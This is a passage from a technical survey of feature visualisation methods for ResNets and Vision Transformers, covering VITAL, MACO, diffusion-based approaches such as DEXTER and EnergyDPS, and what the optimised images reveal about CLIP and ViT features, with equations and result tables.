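where $a_j$ is its activation, $w_{jk}$ is its weight to unit $k$ in the next layer, and $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$. Suppose that an ear channel has an activation of 4 and a weight of 2 to the target unit, while a background channel has an activation of 6 and a weight of 0. The target's activation is 8, and all of it goes to the ear channel. VITAL then matches activation times relevance, which is 4 × 8 = 32 for the ear and 6 × 0 = 0 for the background.

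In this example, the product for the background channel is zero whatever the image shows, so the loss no longer rewards a background but doesn't penalise one either. Görgün and colleagues show a similar case in a ResNet-50, where two channels in an earlier block were active on a patch chosen for an ear unit, one on the ears and one on the background. LRP gave high relevance only to the ear channel. Comparing images made with and without LRP showed that the relevance scores helped keep irrelevant features out.

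Relevance weighting does not remove backgrounds that a unit uses. When Görgün and colleagues visualised five CRAFT concepts for the class "rabbit", one image showed grass because that concept's direction responded to grass.

### The comparison of 2025

Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with four other methods on five networks trained on ImageNet. These included ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with some design choices borrowed from transformers. For each network and method, they made three images per class. They then tested how often the visualised network assigned an image to the intended class, and how often CLIP picked the right class name out of 1,000. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the visualised network's accuracy and the second is CLIP's, both in per cent:

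| Network | VITAL | DeepInversion | Plug-In Inversion | MACO | Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.90 / 66.62 | 100 / 29.90 | 100 / 17.53 | 29.43 / 12.87 | 21.30 / 6.73 |
| ConvNeXt | 99.97 / 63.53 | – | 100 / 1.97 | 66.07 / 7.20 | 60.07 / 2.77 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.93 / 58.70 | 100 / 10.00 | 100 / 11.00 | 9.20 / 9.33 | 15.53 / 4.87 |
| ViT-L/16 | 99.80 / 68.17 | – | 100 / 15.70 | 44.33 / 3.93 | 25.30 / 1.67 |
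| ViT-L/32 | 89.60 / 55.97 | – | 100 / 38.47 | 24.87 / 17.53 | 17.03 / 10.30 |

CLIP's accuracy is the better test because CLIP was not used to make the images. VITAL has by far the highest CLIP accuracy on every network. For ViT-L/16, CLIP's accuracy was slightly higher on VITAL's images (68.17%) than on real photographs that the ViT had classified correctly (64.78%).

The visualised network's own accuracy is much less informative. Plug-In Inversion reached 100% on all five networks, yet CLIP classified only 1.97% of its ConvNeXt images correctly. For VITAL on a ResNet-50, high accuracy follows almost directly from the loss. The logits are weighted sums of the channel averages in the last layer, and sorting a channel's values does not change their average. If the image matches every reference list in that layer, each of its logits equals the average of that logit over the reference photographs.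 The published probabilities fit this explanation: ResNet-50's output for real tigers was 86.3% "tiger" and 13.6% "tiger cat", compared with 86.1% and 13.8% for VITAL's image.

MACO and the Fourier method maximise the logit directly, so their low accuracy on the visualised network is surprising. A difference in scale may explain it. Optimisation uses only enlarged crops of the image, but the test uses the whole image, in which everything is much smaller. Results at higher resolution support this explanation. Görgün and colleagues found MACO's images easier to read at 1,024 pixels than at 224, but ResNet-50's accuracy on them fell from 29.43% to 2.10%. Images that people find clearer can evidently score lower on the test, so it probably exaggerates VITAL's lead over MACO.

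In this comparison, Görgün and colleagues gave the Fourier method the same crops and noise as MACO, so the two methods differed only in that MACO fixes the magnitudes. On every network, CLIP recognised between 1.7 and 2.6 times as many of MACO's images as of the Fourier method's. Fixing the magnitudes therefore helps, though both methods remain far behind VITAL.

### Why FID values do not carry over

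An FID value depends on which network supplies the features. With $m_1$ and $m_2$ for the average feature vectors of the two sets of images, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ for the matrices that describe how their features vary together,

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m_1 - m_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_1 + C_2 - 2(C_1 C_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

Multiplying all the features by 10 multiplies the FID by 100, so the values depend on how large a network's features are. According to the documentation of *pytorch-fid 0.3.0*, the software that Görgün and colleagues used, even using another layer of the same network changes the magnitude of the score.

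Fel and colleagues report an FID of 241.7 for MACO on a ViT, calculated from Inception-v3 features of centre-cropped images. For one set of MACO images on ViT-L/16, Görgün and colleagues report an FID of 371.54 with ResNet-50 features and 946.96 with the ViT's own. None of these differences shows that one set of images is better than another. The main text of the VITAL paper attributes its FID values to ResNet-50 features, but the supplement attributes the same values to each visualised network's own features. The use of different networks' features explains why MACO has an FID of 1.80 on DenseNet-121 and 2,318.90 on ViT-L/32.

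Even the ranking of methods by FID can depend on which network's features are used. On ViT-L/32, MACO has a lower FID than the Fourier method with ResNet-50 features (280.77 against 331.86) but a higher one with the ViT's own features (2,318.90 against 1,983.09). VITAL has a lower FID than both methods on all five networks with either set of features. On ResNet-50, however, DeepInversion has a lower FID than VITAL (35.76 against 58.79), although CLIP recognises fewer than half as many of DeepInversion's images as of VITAL's.

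### The unit or its examples?

VITAL's images are easier to recognise for CLIP and for the people in Görgün and colleagues' user study. But VITAL fits the images to real examples, so they may show features the examples share instead of the features needed to activate the unit. Zhou and colleagues also say that hand-designed constraints, including VITAL's, may introduce external biases.

The problem is most serious for class images. In the version used for the comparison, the loss contains neither the class logit nor the weights of the classification layer, so the class affects the image only through the choice of photographs. Replacing the weights of ResNet-50's classification layer with random numbers would not change VITAL's tiger image. The image does depend on the rest of the network, because VITAL can reproduce only features that the matched layers represent, but it cannot show which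 of these features the tiger logit uses.

Activation maximisation produced images of dumbbells with arms attached because the arms raised the class logit. VITAL would produce arms whenever the reference photographs contained them and some channels responded to them, even if arms had no effect on the network's dumbbell logit.

Görgün and colleagues tested how the results depend on the reference set, using class images from ResNet-50:

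| Reference photographs | Accuracy of ResNet-50 | Accuracy of CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 from the class | 99.47% | 57.60% |
| 50 from the class | 99.90% | 66.62% |
| 100 from the class | 99.77% | 65.67% |
| From the test set instead of the training set | 99.27% | 61.63% |
| With 5 from other classes | 99.97% | 61.03% |
| With 10 from other classes | 99.83% | 56.20% |
| With 20 from other classes | 99.93% | 47.30% |

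The method clearly does not need many photographs, or the ones the network saw in training. Görgün and colleagues also see the last three rows as a sign of stability, since CLIP still recognises more of these images than of MACO's. However, the same rows support the objection, because the images got worse as photographs of other classes entered the reference set, even though the network and the class unit stayed the same. ResNet-50's own accuracy did not reflect this decline.

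In another experiment, they divided the training photographs of a class into ten clusters and made an image for each. The images differed between clusters, although the class unit was always the same. This shows the variety within a class and also helps with polysemantic units. One ResNet-50 channel responded to both burritos and dogs' bodies, and VITAL produced a separate image for each. But the choice of photographs again determines much of what the image shows.

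Görgün and colleagues checked whether the generated images activate their target units by comparing the images for 90 internal ResNet-50 units with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. The chance that a generated image activated the unit more strongly than one of these photographs did was 56% for VITAL, 26% for MACO and 31% for the Fourier method. VITAL's images therefore activate a unit about as strongly as its top photographs do. This shows that they don't miss the target altogether, but an image that reproduced both the ear and an irrelevant background would also do so.

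Relevance weighting answers the objection most directly because it brings the target unit back into the loss. When Görgün and colleagues applied it to the class "agaric", the image showed only the mushroom's cap and the colour of its spore print, rather than the whole mushroom. They describe a trade-off between images that people understand easily and images that are faithful to the network's reasoning. By their account, the version that scored highly in the comparison is the less faithful one.

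They judged the effect of relevance weighting by looking at examples. They also tried calculating relevance with guided backpropagation, but did not measure whether either method identifies the features a unit depends on. Their images for inner units all come from ResNet-50, and they leave a version of LRP designed for transformers to future work. For ViTs, the published evidence therefore covers only class images without relevance weighting.

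A more decisive test would be to replace the backgrounds of the reference photographs and keep only the altered photographs on which the unit's activation stays the same. If VITAL's image then showed the new background, it would include something the unit does not need. Running this test with and without relevance weighting would measure how much of the problem the weighting solves.

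## Generative models as image priors

VITAL keeps an image natural by comparing its activations with those of real photographs. A generative model, which is a network trained to produce new images that resemble its training photographs, imposes a stronger constraint. The optimiser searches only among the images that the generator can produce, instead of among all possible images. With $G$ for the generator and $z$ for its input, called a code, the aim is to find

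$$z^* = \arg\max_z \big[\, a(G(z)) - \lambda \lVert z \rVert \,\big], \qquad x^* = G(z^*)$$

At each step, the generator turns the current code into an image, and the network under study processes it. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the unit back through the pixels and the generator to the code, which is the only part that changes. In an early version, the code had 4,096 numbers and the image had 154,587 colour values, so the generator could produce only a tiny fraction of possible images and could not produce most of those that look like static.

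### The first generators

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to fool a second network that tries to tell its images from photographs. Their generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations of one CaffeNet layer. The images for CaffeNet's classes looked almost real, but quality was lower for GoogLeNet and lower still for ResNet-50. They suggested that the generator suited networks similar to CaffeNet, or that gradients travel less well through deeper networks.

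The images for a class also tended to look alike. Every image for "cardoon", for example, was a close-up of the plant against a green background. To get more variety, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, treated visualisation as random sampling and gave each step three parts:

$$x' = x + \epsilon_1 \nabla \log p(x) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \log p(y \mid x) + \epsilon_3 n$$

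Here $x'$ is the new image, $\nabla$ the gradient with respect to the image, and $n$ random noise. The first part moves the image towards natural images in general, the second moves it towards class $y$, and the third adds noise so that repeated runs produce different images. Activation maximisation without a regulariser keeps only the second part. The first part comes from a network trained to remove noise, because the change it makes to an image points towards more natural images. Diffusion models apply the same idea at many noise levels.

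### Whose details are they?

Some details in a realistic picture may come from the generator instead of the network under study. Suppose a unit responds only to black spots on red. If the generator's training images show this pattern mostly on ladybirds, it may draw a complete ladybird on a leaf, although the legs and the leaf do not activate the unit. Conversely, if a unit responds most to a pattern that never occurs in photographs, the generator may be unable to draw it, and the picture will show something more ordinary.

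The early GAN work contains evidence that both the target network and the generator shape the image. A generator trained on ImageNet produced ballrooms and jail cells when the target network classified scenes, so the target clearly influenced the content. But the choice of generator affected the layout. With CaffeNet as the target, generators that used codes from convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while those that used codes from fully connected layers produced coherent objects. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the fragments to harder optimisation and argue that the coherent structure comes from CaffeNet. They also took grass in the image for "lawn mower" as a sign that the class neuron responds to grass, but a generator that had learned to draw lawn mowers on lawns might have added the grass anyway.

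### Learning a prompt

Diffusion models start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time until an image remains. Many of them, including Stable Diffusion, take a text prompt, which the optimiser can also adjust. *Diffexplainer* (2024) optimises a "soft" prompt, made of vectors that take the place of words but need not correspond to any, so people cannot read the prompt and have to look at the images instead.

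*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) optimises a prompt of real words. It starts with a sentence such as "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___" and has BERT, a language model, fill the blanks. A learned vector placed before the sentence influences which words BERT chooses. Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed sentence, the classifier processes the image, and the gradient of the target activation passes back through all three models to the learned vector. The gradient is very weak after such a long path, so a second loss rewards BERT for predicting the words that have worked best so far. The classifier assigned 75% of the images to the intended class with this second loss, but only 12% without it.

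Carnemolla and colleagues compared prompts on 30 ImageNet classes. For 15 of them, the five most important features in the classifier's second-to-last layer showed the object itself ("core" features). For the other 15, all five showed something that merely tends to accompany it ("spurious" features). The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier assigned to the intended class:

| Prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features |
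|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43% | 86% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41% | 79% |
| Captions of DiffExplainer's images | 33% | 48% |
| DEXTER | 63% | 88% |

For classes with core features, the optimisation added almost nothing. Stable Diffusion can already generate a lion, and a picture of an ordinary lion activates the "lion" class. The gain for the other classes is more interesting because the prompt had to contain something that the class name does not. None of the five features for "dog sled", for example, included a sled. However, the results varied so much between classes that a difference of 20 points across 15 classes is not conclusive.

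Carnemolla and colleagues also tested DEXTER on classifiers with a known bias. They trained one to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties, using data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older. A language model then wrote a report from captions of DEXTER's images. For the younger group, the report did mention the excess of men, but only as a slight tendency, after possible biases in skin tone and facial features. The researchers had manipulated only gender, so the other two suspected biases could easily have come from Stable Diffusion or the language model.

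Words also leave out much of what a unit may respond to. A prompt can describe stripes but can hardly specify their exact spacing, angle and position, so the diffusion model determines these. In a study with 100 participants, DEXTER's images matched a feature's meaning or context better, while DiffExplainer's matched its shape, texture and colour better. Vectors not tied to words can apparently carry more visual detail.

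### The distribution that EnergyDPS aims for

Zhou and colleagues do without a prompt. Their method, EnergyDPS (energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling), uses the activation itself to steer the diffusion model. It aims for a whole distribution of images instead of a single best one. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of image $x$ among natural images, $s(x)$ the activation of the chosen feature, and $q$ the distribution of the images shown to the viewer. The images should activate the feature with an average strength of at least $m$, but otherwise $q$ should stay as close to $p$ as possible. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

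$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The solution has the form

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\beta s(x)}\big]$$

To see why, solve this formula for $p(x)$ and substitute the result into the divergence. For any distribution $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\beta) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_q[s(x)] - \log Z$$

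If $m$ is higher than the average activation of natural images, we can choose the positive $\beta$ for which $q_\beta$ has an average activation of $m$. Every distribution that meets the requirement then has a divergence of at least $\beta m - \log Z$. Only $q_\beta$ reaches this bound, because the first term on the right is zero only for $q_\beta$.

Three images are enough to show the effect. Suppose that a feature responds to tennis balls and, more weakly, to tennis courts:

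| Image | Activation $s$ | Natural share ($\beta = 0$) | Share at $\beta = 2.3$ | Share at $\beta = 4.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 0 | 90% | 32% | 1% |
| Tennis court | 1 | 9% | 32% | 8% |
| Tennis ball | 2 | 1% | 36% | 91% |
| Average activation | | 0.11 | 1.04 | 1.90 |

At $\beta = 2.3$, the factor $e^{\beta s}$ is 1 for the meadow, 10 for the court and 100 for the ball. Multiplying by the natural shares gives 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, and dividing by their sum, $Z = 2.8$, gives the shares in the table. The divergence from the natural distribution is 1.36. A mixture of only meadows and balls, or of only courts and balls, could reach the same average activation, but the divergence would be 1.74 or 2.33 respectively. As $\beta$ grows, nearly all the weight moves to the tennis ball, which is also what activation maximisation would find.

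The formula also implies that any other distribution $q$ with the same average activation as $q_\beta$ is further from natural images than $q_\beta$ is, by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\beta)$. If no prompt produces $q_\beta$, prompt-based methods cannot avoid this extra distance.

### Sampling from it

At each denoising step, a diffusion model predicts the finished image from the current noisy one. EnergyDPS runs this prediction through the network under study and moves the noisy image slightly in the direction that raises the target feature's activation. The same diffusion model works for any feature without retraining.

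The result only approximates $q_\beta$. A noisy image could still turn into many different pictures, and exact guidance would require averaging $e^{\beta s}$ over all of them. EnergyDPS instead uses the activation of a single predicted image. Early on, this prediction is a blurred average, which may not activate the feature even if some of the possible pictures would. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the approximation and accept it because an exact method would need new training for each feature. They also switch the guidance off whenever the activation exceeds a set limit, a step that is not in the formula. In practice, $p$ is the distribution learned by a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which differs from the distribution of natural images.

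### Results on DINOv3

The main experiment used 100 random transcoder features from layer 20 of a convolutional DINOv3 model. Zhou and colleagues tuned each method until its images activated a feature about as strongly as the four photographs that activated it most. They measured image quality with two automatic scores, QualiCLIP and NRQM. Four people who did not know which method had produced the images also rated sets of four from 1 to 4 on how clearly each set showed a common concept.

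| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.5 | 2.02 | 48 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 1.79 | 217 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.8 | 2.88 | 96 |

The human ratings in the table are averages of the four raters' published scores. The paper's averages differ slightly (1.92, 1.95 and 2.92), but EnergyDPS is well ahead with either set. Much of its lead over MACO comes from one rater, who gave MACO 1.02 and EnergyDPS 3.57. The other three preferred EnergyDPS by only 0.13 to 0.42 points. The MACO baseline is also doubtful, since it apparently optimised pixels directly.

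The automatic scores provide little information about the feature, because a diffusion model should produce good-looking images whatever it depicts. The human ratings are more relevant, but they only measure whether people see a common concept, which may not be what activates the feature. If the generator added the same irrelevant background to every image, the ratings might even go up.

DiffExplainer's result is surprising given the argument about prompts. Its soft prompts evidently carried enough information to excite the features, since they reached nearly the same activation as EnergyDPS, yet people rarely recognised a common concept in the images. The optimiser may have found unusual vectors whose images contain patterns that affect the network but mean little to people. DEXTER's real words, by contrast, failed to activate a feature in the one case that Zhou and colleagues report. Its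 best image reached an activation of 1.4, compared with about 15 for the other methods.

### Are optimised images and top photographs biased?

Zhou and colleagues argue that activation maximisation is biased because the most probable image can be very untypical. For example, if every pixel value is drawn independently from a bell curve around grey, the most probable image is uniformly grey, but in practice no sample looks like that. With as few as 100 pixels, the chance that a sample lies less than half the usual distance from uniform grey is below one in a million. The image that activates a unit most strongly may be just as unlike the images that normally activate it.

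This is correct, but it is an objection only if the image is meant to be typical. A researcher who wants to know what excites a unit most may prefer an exaggerated image, as a caricature makes a person's features easier to see. A diffusion model can also introduce the bias that the researchers see in hand-designed constraints, and they accept that their model may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

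Their criticism of dataset examples concerns cut-offs. If a researcher shows only photographs with an activation above some threshold, most of them will lie just above it, and a slightly different threshold will select different photographs. In one calculation, the divergence between two such selections is infinite, however close the thresholds are. This is mostly due to the choice of divergence, which becomes infinite even if raising the threshold removes only one photograph in a thousand. The problem exists but is modest. When measured with a distance that avoids this flaw, in a toy model with two-dimensional points in place of images, a small increase in the required average activation changed the thresholded selection by 1.7% to 3.5% and the EnergyDPS target by 1.3% to 1.9%.

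It matters even less for the usual practice of showing the top few photographs, because the cut-off for the four strongest out of more than a million is extremely high, even if all four lie close to it. A better objection is that the top photographs cover only the high end of the activation range. For one feature, EnergyDPS images with low activations showed green surfaces with lines, like a sports court, and only the strongest showed a tennis ball. This is useful, but photographs chosen from several activation levels could reveal the same thing. Zhou and colleagues did not include photographs in the human ratings, so the study does not show that EnergyDPS explains features better than photographs do.

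The paper reports that finding the top photographs of a feature takes 4,252 seconds, but a single pass through the dataset can record the activations of all features, so speed is a weaker argument than it appears.

### Changing a feature and reconstructing the image

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, use a generative model without searching for an image. They start from a photograph, raise or lower one SAE feature inside a ViT, and convert the altered patch tokens back into an image. The ViTs were DINOv3-L/16 and SigLIP 2, and the decoder, RAEv2, reconstructs images from their patch tokens. If $z_p$ is the feature's activation at patch $p$, $w$ its direction and $\gamma$ the factor by which it changes, the new token is

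$$h_p' = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\, z_p\, w$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature, and $\gamma = 2$ doubles it. Adding only the difference to the original token avoids the SAE's error in reconstructing the whole token. The change applies only to the patches that account for most of the feature's activation.

Unlike a single generated picture, a pair of reconstructions lets the viewer look only at the differences, so details that the decoder adds to both do not mislead. In one example, the photographs that activated a feature most showed birds with pale tails, often in flight, so the feature might have represented the tail's colour, its position or flight itself. Raising the feature's value turned the tail white, which suggests that the feature represents colour.

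To measure the benefit, Gu and colleagues showed a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked which of two new photographs would activate the feature more, a task where guessing would be right half the time. They used 1,000 features for each of eight combinations of dataset and ViT.

| Evidence | Birds (NABirds), DINOv3 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | Average of all eight |
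|---|---|---|---|
| Top photographs | 66.3% | 74.7% | 66.8% |
| Top photographs and reconstructions | 68.2% | 71.4% | 67.5% |
| Top and bottom photographs | 73.0% | 76.9% | 71.7% |
| Top and bottom photographs and reconstructions | 74.8% | 76.2% | 72.7% |

When the model also had both kinds of photograph, reconstructions helped in seven of the eight combinations, but only by about one point on average. Photographs that do *not* activate the feature helped five times as much and require no generator.

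The reconstructions are also not always reliable. Gu and colleagues fed them back into the ViT to check whether the feature had changed in the intended direction. It had changed as intended in 87.0% of cases for features of the CLS token, which they changed indirectly through many patch features, but in only 64.4% of cases for features of patch tokens. A reconstruction that fails this test may show how the decoder reacts to unfamiliar tokens instead of what the feature means.

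### Separating the network from the generator

The most direct way to check which parts of an image come from the network is to use several generators. If a unit responds to spots, a generator trained on animals might produce a leopard and one trained on faces might produce freckles. The spots are then more likely to come from the network, and the rest from the generators. Zhou and colleagues repeated their experiment with a diffusion model trained only on faces. QualiCLIP fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and NRQM hardly changed, and both scores were still higher than MACO's. But these scores measure image quality, and they did not test whether the two generators showed the same concept for the same feature.

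Guidance with EnergyDPS does change the generator's usual output, although some of the added content could still be irrelevant to the feature. One test compared 2,000 guided images for a single feature with unguided ones using KID, which, like FID, measures the distance between two sets of images. The distance was 0.32 between two unguided sets. Between guided and unguided images, it was 29.7 when the guided images had an average activation of 6.2, and 64.7 when the average was 16.2.

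Measuring an image's activation can expose failures such as DEXTER's, but a high activation does not show that the feature responds to everything in the picture. Zhou and colleagues guided the diffusion model with both a feature and a text prompt describing a great white shark. As they increased the prompt's weight, the content of the images changed completely, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They present this as a warning against adding text guidance, but it applies equally to the generator's own biases, which could also add content without lowering the activation. Covering parts of the finished image and measuring the activation again would show which parts the activation depends on.

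Random units can serve as a control because a generator that makes everything look meaningful should do so for them too. When Zhou and colleagues compared neurons with transcoder features, most of the random neurons did not get a clear rating, so the generator alone does not guarantee a clear concept. Gu and colleagues ran a similar control for CLS features. Changing the patch features their method identified as important altered the target by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for random active features. Larger changes to the important features explain part of this gap, but the effect per unit of change was still almost ten times as strong. A network with random weights would be a stricter control for EnergyDPS, since any recognisable objects in the resulting images would have to come from the generator.

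## What the images of ResNets and Vision Transformers show

An optimised image shows one way to activate a unit strongly, but there may be other ways, and the one shown may not be common. Researchers therefore usually also look at the photographs that activate a unit most before naming its feature, and sometimes test the name in a separate experiment, though these kinds of evidence are not always consistent.

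### Object parts and surroundings in ResNet-50

In ResNets trained on ImageNet, most features that researchers have named are textures, surroundings or parts of objects. The largest collection is Lens, where Fel and colleagues show MACO images of a ResNet-50's CRAFT concepts for all 1,000 classes beside patches of real images.

Görgün and colleagues made VITAL images for concepts of the same kind, also from a ResNet-50, and named the top five for four animals:

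| Class | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Rabbit | Face, ear, fur, grass, "surface" |
| Bear | Ear, face, leg, water, spiky fur |
| Tabby cat | Face, striped fur, whisker, brown fur, white fur |
| German shepherd | Face, ear, leg, body, grass |

Sixteen of the twenty concepts belong to the animal and the other four to its surroundings. CRAFT finds the concepts in the activations of photographs, so the claim that the network represents grass is based on those activations, and the optimised image only illustrates it.

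Single channels in the same network show similar content. For each of three classes, Görgün and colleagues calculated which three channels in the second-to-last layer were most relevant and made a VITAL image of each channel. The images for "zebra" showed stripes and fur texture. Those for a dog class showed legs, ears and fur of particular colours, which would help distinguish ImageNet's many dog breeds. MACO's images of the same channels were harder to read, especially for the animals.

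For "pineapple", the images showed groups of fruit instead of a single pineapple. Görgün and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting, since many of the training photographs show pineapples that way. The relevance scores suggest that these channels contribute to the pineapple logit. But VITAL fits its images to patches of training photographs, so the groups could come partly from the patches. An overfitted network would also do worse on new photographs, such as one of a single pineapple on a bare table, but Görgün and colleagues did not test this.

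Some channels have no single theme. Channel 909 responds to mattresses and racing cars, channel 1431 to abacuses and bell peppers, and channel 1524 to submarines, lotion and bulbuls, which are songbirds. The evidence for these combinations is mainly real patches, which the researchers clustered before making a separate VITAL image for each theme.

### Multimodal neurons in CLIP's ResNets

ResNets trained on captioned images have much more abstract features. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models, mainly RN50x4, an enlarged ResNet-50. They call a neuron multimodal if it responds to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words. For example, neuron 244 responds to photographs of Spider-Man and of spiders, to comic-book drawings, and to pictures of the word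 "spider". By contrast, a face detector in GoogLeNet responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

The optimised image of such a neuron can mislead on its own. For a neuron that detects Jesus Christ, the image shows him as a baby in the arms of the Virgin Mary, which a viewer could take for a picture of motherhood. The viewer needs other images to see that the neuron also responds to crosses, crowns of thorns and his written name. To show more of what a neuron responds to, Goh and colleagues made "faceted" visualisations, which steer the optimiser towards a certain kind of image, such as text, faces, logos or architecture.

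They classified a sample of 50 neurons and found that 76% were interpretable, 18% responded to several unrelated but interpretable things, and 6% made no sense to them. Because the sample was so small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. The percentages are also weak evidence of what optimised images show on their own, because the researchers also looked at the top photographs and the most activating English words. They struggled to get feature visualisation to work at all on the largest CLIP models and could not identify why.

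Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images across the whole activation range of a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. More than 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations related to Trump. Photographs of associates such as Mike Pence activated the neuron more weakly, while rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. produced strongly negative activations. An image that maximises the neuron's activation cannot show these negative responses.

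A separate experiment confirmed that written words affect CLIP's predictions. When the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the work, also lists harmful associations. A "Middle East" neuron is associated with terrorism, and another neuron fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. But a catalogue of neurons will miss some of what CLIP has learned. CLIP often recognised that the researchers' own photographs came from San Francisco, yet the researchers found no neuron for the city. They suspect that the information lies in a direction or some more complicated structure.

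### From edges to objects in a ViT

In a ViT trained to classify, features become more complex with depth, as they do in convolutional networks. Ghiasi and colleagues visualised feed-forward units of ViT-B/32 with their augmentation recipe. Images from early layers show edges and textures, those from deeper layers show parts of objects, and those from the last layers show whole objects. The researchers based this description on how the optimised images look, pairing them with the photographs that activated the units most strongly, and did not count how many channels in each layer fit it.

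Nguyen, Dinh and colleagues argue in *Vision Transformer Visualization* (2022) that even a ViT's first filters respond to types of object, because each filter covers 16 by 16 pixels, compared with the 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 they cite for convolutional networks. They made their pictures by multiplying a filter with every patch of a photograph, pixel by pixel, and reassembling the results, rather than by optimising an image. In these pictures, filter 714 brought out elephants and fish, and filter 732 brought out dogs and cats.

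This is weak evidence, because the elephant was already in the photograph and its outline is still visible after the multiplication. The filter only computes a weighted sum of the 768 colour values in one patch, so it cannot distinguish an elephant's flank from a wall with the same pattern. An image optimised for it would repeat the filter's pattern in every patch.

Activation maps show which patches of a photograph activate a unit. For one unit in layer 5 of ViT-B/16, the optimised image looked like gravel. The photograph that activated the unit most showed a lizard on a gravel road, and the unit was active on the gravel but not on the lizard. A unit in layer 6 seemed to detect grass together with snow, and in a photograph of a wolf it was active only on the ground around the animal. The photographs support what the optimised images suggest and show that both features belong to backgrounds.

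The maps trace such regions in every layer except the last, where they become almost uniform because the last block spreads information across all the patches.

### Backgrounds and fine detail

Ghiasi and colleagues also noticed that optimised images from ViTs had better backgrounds than those from convolutional networks. To test whether ViTs also make more use of backgrounds in photographs, they masked ImageNet photographs either inside or outside a box marked around the object. The table shows how often the correct class was among the network's top five predictions. The last two columns are percentages of the accuracy on whole photographs.

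| Network | Whole photograph | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 98.4% | 93.9 | 28.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 95.6 | 31.6 |
| ViT-L/32 | 99.3% | 93.9 | 31.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | 99.6% | 96.2 | 33.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 89.7 | 18.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 98.9% | 90.7 | 19.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 96.1% | 86.8 | 15.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 96.6% | 89.6 | 17.5 |

Every ViT did better than every convolutional network, both when shown only the background and when shown only the object. Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that ViTs use background information better but depend on it less. They note that the box around an object also contains some background, which may have helped the ViTs when the rest of the background was missing.

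A simpler explanation for both results may be that ViTs cope better with photographs that have a large part missing, whatever that part shows. The photographs also came from the training set, so a network could have memorised some of them and recognised them by their backgrounds. Masking random areas of the same size in photographs from outside the training set would test the first explanation and rule out the second, but it would not explain why the backgrounds look better in the optimised images.

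To test reliance on texture, Ghiasi and colleagues removed the high frequencies from ImageNet test images. ResNet accuracy fell sharply, while ViT accuracy fell much less. This is consistent with Jiang and Chen's finding that the gradient of ViT-B/16 has less high-frequency content than that of ResNet-50.

This finding is compatible with the excess of high frequencies that Fel and colleagues found in images optimised for a ViT. A network can recognise a blurred dog even if an optimiser can raise its "dog" logit by adding the right fine pattern.

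### Abstract themes in CLIP's ViTs

Ghiasi and colleagues applied the same recipe to CLIP models with a ViT as image encoder and found features for themes that objects share without looking alike:

| Layer | Optimised image | Top ImageNet photographs | Suggested theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Skulls and tombstones | Bloody weapons, zombies, skeletons | Morbidity |
| 10 | A disco ball | Loudspeakers, a record player, a performer | Music |
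| 5 | Sharp boundaries | Separate pictures side by side, such as the steps in taking an iPod apart | "Before and after", "step by step" |
| Not given | A crowd of people | Many copies of one kind of object | Repetition |

The evidence for the themes comes mainly from the photographs. From the optimised image alone, the second feature would seem to respond to disco balls and the last one to crowds. The photographs have limits too, because they all come from ImageNet and each theme is only a person's summary of a few of them. For morbidity and for music, Ghiasi and colleagues showed seven of the ten photographs that activated the feature most strongly. A better test would use other images with the same theme, including some without any familiar object.

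They report that ViTs trained only as classifiers lack such features, and attribute the difference to captions, which describe far more than 1,000 kinds of object. The work on RN50x4 supports this, because that network is a ResNet trained on captions and also has neurons for abstract concepts, including some for repeated objects. Training on captions therefore seems to matter more for these features than the choice between a ResNet and a ViT. But the comparison is informal, as neither study counted abstract features in matched networks trained with and without captions.

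### CLIP's associations with a prompt

Kazemi and colleagues optimised images to match whole prompts, mostly with a CLIP ViT-B/16. The images can combine things that rarely occur together, such as a panda and a chemistry laboratory. The image for "an interested person" has exaggerated ears, and the one for a person jumping in a park shows a blurred figure.

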